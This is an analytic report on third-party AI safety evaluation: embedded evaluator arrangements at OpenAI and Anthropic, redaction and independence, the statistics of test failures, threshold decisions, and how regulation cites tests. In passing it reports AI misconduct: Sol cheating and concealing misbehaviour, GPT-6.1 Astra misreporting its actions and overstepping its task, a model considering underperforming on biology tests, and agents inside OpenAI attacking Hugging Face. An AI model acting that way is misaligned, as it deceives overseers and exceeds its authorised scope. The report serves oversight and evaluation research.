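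OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Two of the evaluators, Transluce and Apollo Research, described their own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively.

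| Arrangement | Scope | Team and timing | Contact with staff | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge it publicly | Anthropic has no veto over findings |
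| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Agreed in November 2026 | Depends on what the assessment needs | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
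| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | On site for six weeks from early December 2026 | Depends on what the assessment needs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Its own report, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Agreed in November 2026 | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Some findings as the work progresses |

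Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit because Transluce will have access to at least one such model and could find a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face attack without being able to tell the public. OpenAI has partly compensated by agreeing that an unredacted version of the findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

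Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof before reporting it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what information was left out.

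### What readers could check in METR's November report

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

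Alongside the study, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic had said in August that they hadn't, so its right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with it about a central safety question.

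Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see less of the evidence than METR did. According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers go faster. METR included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

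METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator could check a simple measurement by repeating it, but might judge ambiguous evidence differently, so readers of the report have to trust METR on the points where another expert would be most likely to disagree.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given others a roadmap and increased the danger METR was worried about. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that this study was separate from the new embedded programme and had begun well before it.

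Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November study, but under the October agreement it can require only narrowly defined redactions. If Anthropic applies that limit strictly, METR's next report should contain more of its evidence. If the report has as many gaps as the November study, the limit will have had little practical effect.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, had already warned against relying too heavily on evaluators' judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Researchers therefore need to see the evidence to develop better standards. Her argument implies that independence matters more when the evidence is secret,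 because other researchers can't then correct a biased evaluator and readers have only the evaluator's reputation to go on.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements don't provide it, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff before they start, and it will decide whether to grant any further access they request.

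The terms also fall short of Apollo's own earlier standard. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Two months later, Apollo accepted a pilot limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

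Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

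OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply makes a reasonable case for starting small, but it doesn't show that the company has kept its promise. Limited access may be enough for a narrow question. For example, Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of alignment tests without reading everyone's messages. It is much less likely to discover a problem that nobody thought to include in its scope. Internal conversations are the most likely place for an outsider to come across a decision like the one in June to let the ExploitGym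 run continue.

The pilots may still produce valuable findings. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and it plans a fuller assessment early that year. It has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how much the narrow terms mattered.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still finalising these contracts, it fired three safety employees. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC interviews. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

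The two accounts could describe the same events. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, a job that involved discussing sensitive matters with outsiders. If an employee told an evaluator more than the company had authorised, the employee might see it as cooperation and the company as a leak. Neither side's public statements settle the question, which depends on what the three employees shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

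Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Even if OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule fairly, employees who don't know what the rule allows may say nothing. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for protection from retaliation, among other minimum conditions. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help employees who are willing to talk but don't want their managers to know.

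### How access can weaken independence

The Hugging Face investigation shows that an evaluator can come under pressure without taking any money. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from a much less complete record.

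OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. But they disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting.

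The researchers deserve credit for disclosing this, and their motive was public-spirited, since other companies might have kept the next incident to themselves if OpenAI had regretted letting them in. But the effect on a reader is much the same as if the researchers had been protecting their own business. Some of the report's emphasis depended on how a developer might react, and nobody outside the investigation can tell how much.

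The trade-off between access and independence arises because developers grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Deeper access gives an evaluator more to lose and exposes it to more confidential information that the developer will want to redact. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that uses only public products can write what it likes, but would have learned about the message board at OpenAI only through news reports.

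Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees it as also borrowing from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The comparison fails because a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their report, whereas Anthropic and METR have only an agreement, which either could presumably decline to renew.

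Evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access, though. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, objecting among other things to the small sample and vague questions in a survey of the company's staff. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is good evidence that a developer may tolerate a critic, at least when it wants to look trustworthy. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because evaluators who soften their reports rarely announce it, and those who are never invited have no report to publish.

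Some measures to protect trade secrets would also make outside evaluations less useful. If an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another, it could not easily repeat METR's Frontier Risk Report, which compared confidential information from four companies. Each evaluator would depend on a single developer for its inside knowledge.

### Who should pay

METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies avoids the most direct conflict of interest. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the November study, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce has similar terms with OpenAI, which covers computing costs, equipment and workspace but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. Free computing could still influence an evaluator that couldn't afford to work without it, but for a short assessment this seems a minor concern compared with the evaluator's need for an invitation from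 the company.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money have to rely on donors. Bak-Coleman objects that many of the Forum's members depend on a small circle of charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. People also move between the Forum's members and the industry. Bak-Coleman points out that the head of one member, Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

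Former employees often know best where to look for problems, so a ban on hiring them would make evaluators less competent. The financial ties are more troubling because they are easier to avoid, but they don't all create the same incentive. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist, which is a good reason to require donors to disclose their holdings, but that alone doesn't show that the ties have changed an evaluator's findings.

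Donations may also be too small to fund all the evaluation needed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work. A handful of nonprofits can review a few companies for a few weeks or months, but continuously checking every leading developer would require many more people, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they would evaluate.

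Pooled funding, which Anthropic says would be better than paying its own evaluator, could provide that money with fewer conflicts of interest. Each developer might pay into a common fund according to its revenue or its spending on computing, and a separate board would hire the evaluators. No evaluator would then depend on the one company it was examining. But a few large developers would probably provide most of the money, so they could try to weaken the system by paying less or by influencing appointments to the board. Government funding would avoid this problem but would expose evaluators to changes in political priorities.

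Who assigns the evaluators may matter more than who pays them. If developers paid into a fund but still picked their own evaluators, the evaluators would have nearly as much reason to please them as they do now. If the board assigned evaluators and rotated them between companies, an evaluator that published an unwelcome report would still have work the following year. A developer could still refuse access, and a fund can't prevent that unless developers agree in advance to admit any evaluator the board assigns.

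## What decisions a test result can support

Even when the evaluator is well informed and independent, a test result supports adding protections much better than it supports going without them, because one success shows that a model has an ability, while a failure shows only that the testers did not find it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted one model and shelved another because of what its tests had found. Anthropic and METR each judged a model to be below a danger threshold that year, but both had to rely heavily on expert opinion.

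### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model fails a task in ten independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 26%. For n failures in a row, the highest compatible rate is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. (These are one-sided limits. The two-sided method behind the earlier intervals for The Last Ones would give 31% for ten failures.)

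A limit of 3% is not very reassuring if attackers can try as often as the testers did, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 failures without a success to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. On The Last Ones, where each attempt can use 100 million tokens, that could take 300 billion tokens.

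Even then, the limit applies only to the task and set-up the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With the Naptime project's new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several. Repeating the test with the original set-up would only have made the 5% figure more precise.

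A success can also mislead if the model cheated or the scoring program made a mistake. Testers can check for these problems by examining what the model did, but they have no similar check for an ability the model never showed.

### The chain behind "below the threshold"

Developers often reason that a model which fails a set of test tasks lacks the dangerous ability those tasks represent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions behind this inference and argue that developers should have to defend them. For a single route to harm, the inference needs four things to be true:

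- **The task is easier than the real harm.** Anyone who could do the harm must also be able to do the task. This fails if there is another way to cause the harm. A model that is bad at inventing weapons might still help someone make one, and two models with different strengths might together get past an obstacle that stops each of them, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.
- **The testers elicited the model's ability well.** For misuse, they have to match the likely attackers. For a model acting on its own, they have to get close to its true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that they have.
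- **The model made an honest effort.** Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safety training sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company didn't think this affected its conclusions. Testers can train a model on worked examples to bring out a skill it is hiding, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has discovered.
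- **There is enough margin for improvement.** The Forum suggests that developers can also treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because better prompts and tools often appear soon after a release.

If each of the four assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 66%. If any of them is false, the model's failure on the test is no longer good evidence of safety, though the model may still be safe.

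Comparing a new model with one already assessed can replace a direct assessment only if the new model is no more capable. Anthropic used this comparison for automated research with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but Mythos 5 was more capable than any of its earlier models, so Anthropic had to assess the threshold directly. The comparison is also less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark might be enough to cross it.

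### Acting before the evidence was complete

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

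Later tests gave stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical.

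By then, the precautions had been in force for more than three weeks. Taking them early would have lost OpenAI some time if Astra had turned out to be less capable, but waiting for proof would have meant that staff spent those weeks using a Critical model under weaker controls.

In practice, "cannot rule out" seems to mean that the evidence makes the higher level a realistic possibility, but OpenAI has not said how strong that evidence must be. The phrase can't be meant literally, because the four assumptions are so hard to establish that a developer could say it about almost any leading model. In April, OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as only High, although its inconclusive search for flaws hardly ruled out Critical.

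The hacking results showed that Astra needed strong protections, but not whether its protections were strong enough for release, which required a different kind of test. In OpenAI's set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have had to get past other protections, such as filters. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, still rated Critical, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

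### A close call on biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting the world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise on defending crops. Six biologists with doctorates each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair planned a defence against an imagined engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Expert graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days instead of 16 hours.

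If specialists and generalists had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. This offers little reassurance, because everyone had access to Mythos 5, and equal performance would itself suggest that the model had made up for the generalists' missing expertise. But the exercise had no group without the model, so it could not measure how much of the result was due to the model.

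The evidence against CB-2 was that Mythos 5 rarely produced original ideas and showed poor judgement. It sometimes carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work.

Anthropic also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts. This is a good reason to expect ordinary users to get less from the model, but it is a weaker argument about CB-2, since a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills.

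This judgement mattered less for the public release, because Fable 5, the public version of the same model, blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and only vetted users could get Mythos 5. But filters don't stop someone who steals the model. Anthropic kept its existing security controls while acknowledging that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model's biology skills. A mistake about CB-2 would probably matter most if the model were stolen.

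In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that Anthropic's judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of them assessing chemical weapons. It also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one test of biological design, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its chemical and biological findings, and the reviewers thought a judgement this subjective needed one.

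### A verdict without a reliable score

A rough measurement can be enough to judge that a model has not reached a distant threshold. In June 2026, METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still judge that the model would not fully automate AI research, because that would have required a much bigger advance than METR's other evidence suggested. Later work supported this judgment, since agents using Sol failed to make substantial progress on an open research question. METR's evidence would be much less useful for a nearer threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol had not reached even the High level for self-improvement, but METR's published conclusion was only that it had not reached Critical.

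METR also asked readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. A regulator could reasonably use the work as an expert second opinion, but not as an official clearance.

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in quite obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A good score on a behaviour test could therefore be a reason for confidence or for suspicion, depending on how the developer trained the model. METR now recommends examining whether training may have suppressed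 evidence of misalignment, which an outsider cannot do without access to the company.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. It also relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

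Tests had shown that the model could behave this way, and the main harm from a false alarm was a delayed product, so OpenAI did not have to prove that the model would do so with customers. The model might have behaved worse because it recognised the tests, but OpenAI would have needed good evidence of that before it could safely ignore the results.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch still depended partly on the threshold it chose. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model may also be more likely to overstep its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name them. GPT-6 Astra,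 which OpenAI did release, had also overstepped its limits in AISI's tests. Without the names of the evaluations and the pass marks, outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour OpenAI will accept.

Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. Withholding a model from users does not by itself stop staff from using it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

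### Whether imperfect tests are good enough

Barnett and Thiergart think that even much more thorough testing could not rule out a dangerous ability or establish how a model would act in new situations, as long as testers only observe behaviour. Tests can therefore show the latest point at which a developer must act, but the right time may have been earlier.

Under one proposal, regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions were very likely to be true. According to the proposal, several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so this rule could stop most frontier development even if the systems passed every test.

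AISI considers tests a key tool for deciding whether a system's protections are sufficient, but doesn't treat them as certificates of safety. It uses automated tests, which take a few days to run, to decide what to investigate further. A full investigation with experts can take several weeks. AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and it doesn't yet know how often they would miss something that a full investigation would catch.

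An imperfect test can still help. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at 20%. A model with the ability would pass their test 80% of the time, and a model without it would never pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5%. If a model with the ability would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 15%.

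Barnett and Thiergart could fairly reply that nobody knows the 80% figure. Testers can estimate it for some kinds of failure, for example by testing models trained to hide a known ability, but not for abilities that nobody has thought of.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that assessors should decide how much evidence they need based on how severe an error could be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. A 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability might be acceptable for a trial with vetted users, which the developer can end, but it would be much harder to accept if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can take back. For this reason, MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation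 Models* (2024) asked for procedures to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a test that finds no dangerous ability cannot certify a model as safe. Their argument is a much weaker objection to using tests to decide when to add protections, investigate further or delay a release, because none of these decisions requires proof that an ability is absent. The table matches common decisions with the tests that can inform them.

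| Decision | Tests that can inform it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Add protections | A confirmed success on a realistic task, or early results close to a threshold | Whether the protections are strong enough |
| Skip deeper testing of a new model | Scores consistently below those of an older model already judged safe | New skills that the benchmarks don't measure |
| Treat a model as below a danger threshold | Hard simulations, trials with and without the model's help, and expert testing, all with strong elicitation | Other routes to the harm, hidden ability and later improvements |
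| Release a dangerous model with safeguards | Jailbreak searches and refusal tests on the final version | Theft of the model and new jailbreaks |
| Publish a model's weights | Capability tests after retraining to remove refusals, with a large safety margin | Improvements that others make later, when nobody can withdraw the model |
| Delay a release because of behaviour | Tests of honesty and of staying within scope, and records of internal incidents | How often the behaviour would occur in real use |
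| Let agents work inside the company | Attacks on monitoring and containment, tests of agents in groups, and reviews of how staff handle alerts | Behaviour that the monitors don't detect |
| Judge whether AI is automating research | Open-ended research tasks and measurements of the company's own research speed | How soon the next model could change the answer |

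## How official guidance refers to tests, and how it could

Premise 5 is that guidance can refer to a test without freezing or spoiling it. This is hard if a law names one test, because some of the leading tests of 2025 could no longer measure the strongest models by late 2026. It is much easier if the law requires tests of a certain quality and a public body keeps a current list of those that qualify. Existing guidance does part of this by describing good testing in some detail, but it leaves developers to choose the tests.

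### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which ones qualify. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting call the chapter one way of meeting some of the Act's duties. A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, has to show that it complies with the Act by other means.

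The chapter's Appendix 3 names no test. It asks for three qualities instead:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is accurate for the setting of the test. Developers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and steps to keep test data out of training.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Developers can show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.
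- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The code requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and the set-up to match how people are likely to use the model. A developer that tested GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-solving only on ARC Prize's Standard harness would struggle to meet the second requirement, because paying customers already had the features that raised its score to over 98%. The code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

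Signatories must test their own models and also bring in independent outside evaluators. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. This helps protect secret test questions, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers.

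A developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that either was on the market before the code came out or has passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other reason to think the new model is materially riskier.

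This exemption is sensible for minor updates, but only if the benchmarks are still hard enough. If both models score 99%, the comparison won't show whether one is much more capable. In CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on a public set of science questions but fell far behind on an unpublished programming test. Under the code, benchmarks should be at least state of the art, which should rule out saturated ones, but the developer makes the initial choice.

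The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator that needs confidential information counts as qualified only if it agrees to protect that information. A developer could therefore offer terms that good evaluators would refuse and then report that it found no one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would need to examine the terms as well as the result of the search.

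### American and international guidance

NIST's guidance is voluntary. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

The second draft of AI 800-1 comes closest to explaining how a regulator could decide which tests to accept. It sorts tests by how closely the task resembles the harm it stands for. In biology, the closest safe test is to make a harmless virus by methods similar to those needed for a dangerous one. A test can also cover one difficult step, or a different task that requires similar skills. The weakest kind is a task much easier than causing the harm, which is useful mainly when a model fails it. The draft says these easier tasks are now often uninformative in biology, because leading models already match human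 experts on them.

The draft's notes cite METR's guidelines on elicitation and several of the tests that METR recommended to the Bureau of Industry and Security, including Cybench, LAB-Bench and eyeballvul. The notes cite these only as examples, and a disclaimer says that naming software or materials in the document does not mean that NIST recommends them.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft advises technical staff on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. It covers only tests that a program or another model can score. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

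The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to go by the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. In July 2026, the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The network advises them to check whether a benchmark is saturated, keep some questions private where possible, and give each version of a test its own number.

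The document does not cover agent evaluations but refers readers to other sources, including METR's example protocol and Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents' reliability. Official guidance therefore already cites METR's work as advice on method. The document includes no request to run METR's tasks or report a time horizon.

Other American initiatives focus on who does the checking. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

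Two California bills take a similar approach. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would create a public record of auditors but would not show that they are competent.

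| Text | Legal force | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | A quality: standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Qualities of tests, and independent outside evaluators |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary | Qualities and methods, with named tests only as examples |
| NIST AI 800-2, first draft | Voluntary | Methods for automated benchmarks |
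| International Network's best practice | Voluntary | Methods for outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor |
| California SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | None unless enacted | Designated certifying organisations |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | None unless enacted | Enrolled auditors |

None of these texts appears to require a particular test. This avoids locking a test in place or making it less useful as a measure, but two developers could both follow the European code and still publish scores that nobody can compare.

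### How long a named test lasts

When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy for the best model. The difference between the two sets is far too small to explain the rise.

The list METR sent to the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2024 became outdated almost as quickly. Within two years, neither of its autonomy measures, SWE-bench Verified and METR's own time horizon, was reliable for the best models. METR had expected this, so it wanted to keep the list out of the rule itself.

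An agency can estimate how long a test like METR's will last. If the best model's time horizon is h, the longest horizon the test can reliably measure is m, and horizons double every d days, the time remaining is:

time remaining = d × log₂(m / h)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's expanded task set, which could measure horizons up to about 16 hours. That limit was three times the model's horizon, or 1.58 doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, models should have reached it about 208 days later, in June 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached it in May.

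The same formula can be used to estimate how often guidance would need revising. Horizons would grow about 48-fold in two years, so if an agency reviewed its tests that often, a test for a model that can do a 40-hour task would need to measure horizons of around 1,900 hours, nearly a working year, to remain usable until the next review. With a review every six months, about 105 hours would be enough. METR could plausibly build a 105-hour test, but timing people on year-long tasks would be impractical.

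Guidance could refer to the latest version of a named test, which would keep the test hard enough but could change the meaning of a threshold. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR expanded its task set. If a rule had required stronger protections above 180 minutes, it would have begun to apply to GPT-5 even though the model hadn't changed. Before relying on each new version, the agency would have to run older models on it and reset the threshold.

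American law makes automatic updates even harder. When a federal regulation incorporates an outside document by reference, it adopts one specific edition, and the agency has to approve any later one. Voluntary guidance avoids this problem, but companies could ignore the test.

### Training to the test and leaked questions

Once a score has consequences, a developer has a reason to train its model with the test in mind. It would train the model to do well on a test of behaviour, but it may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capability. For example, it could remove the knowledge needed for one set of virology questions while leaving the model able to help with closely related work, so the score would fall much more than the danger.

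Astra stayed within its limits in OpenAI's test but not always in AISI's, so its good behaviour may have been too specific to one kind of test. This shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a scenario that the developer knows well, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra to pass the test.

Test designers usually guard against memorisation by keeping some questions hidden. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, it has probably memorised the published ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a new NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

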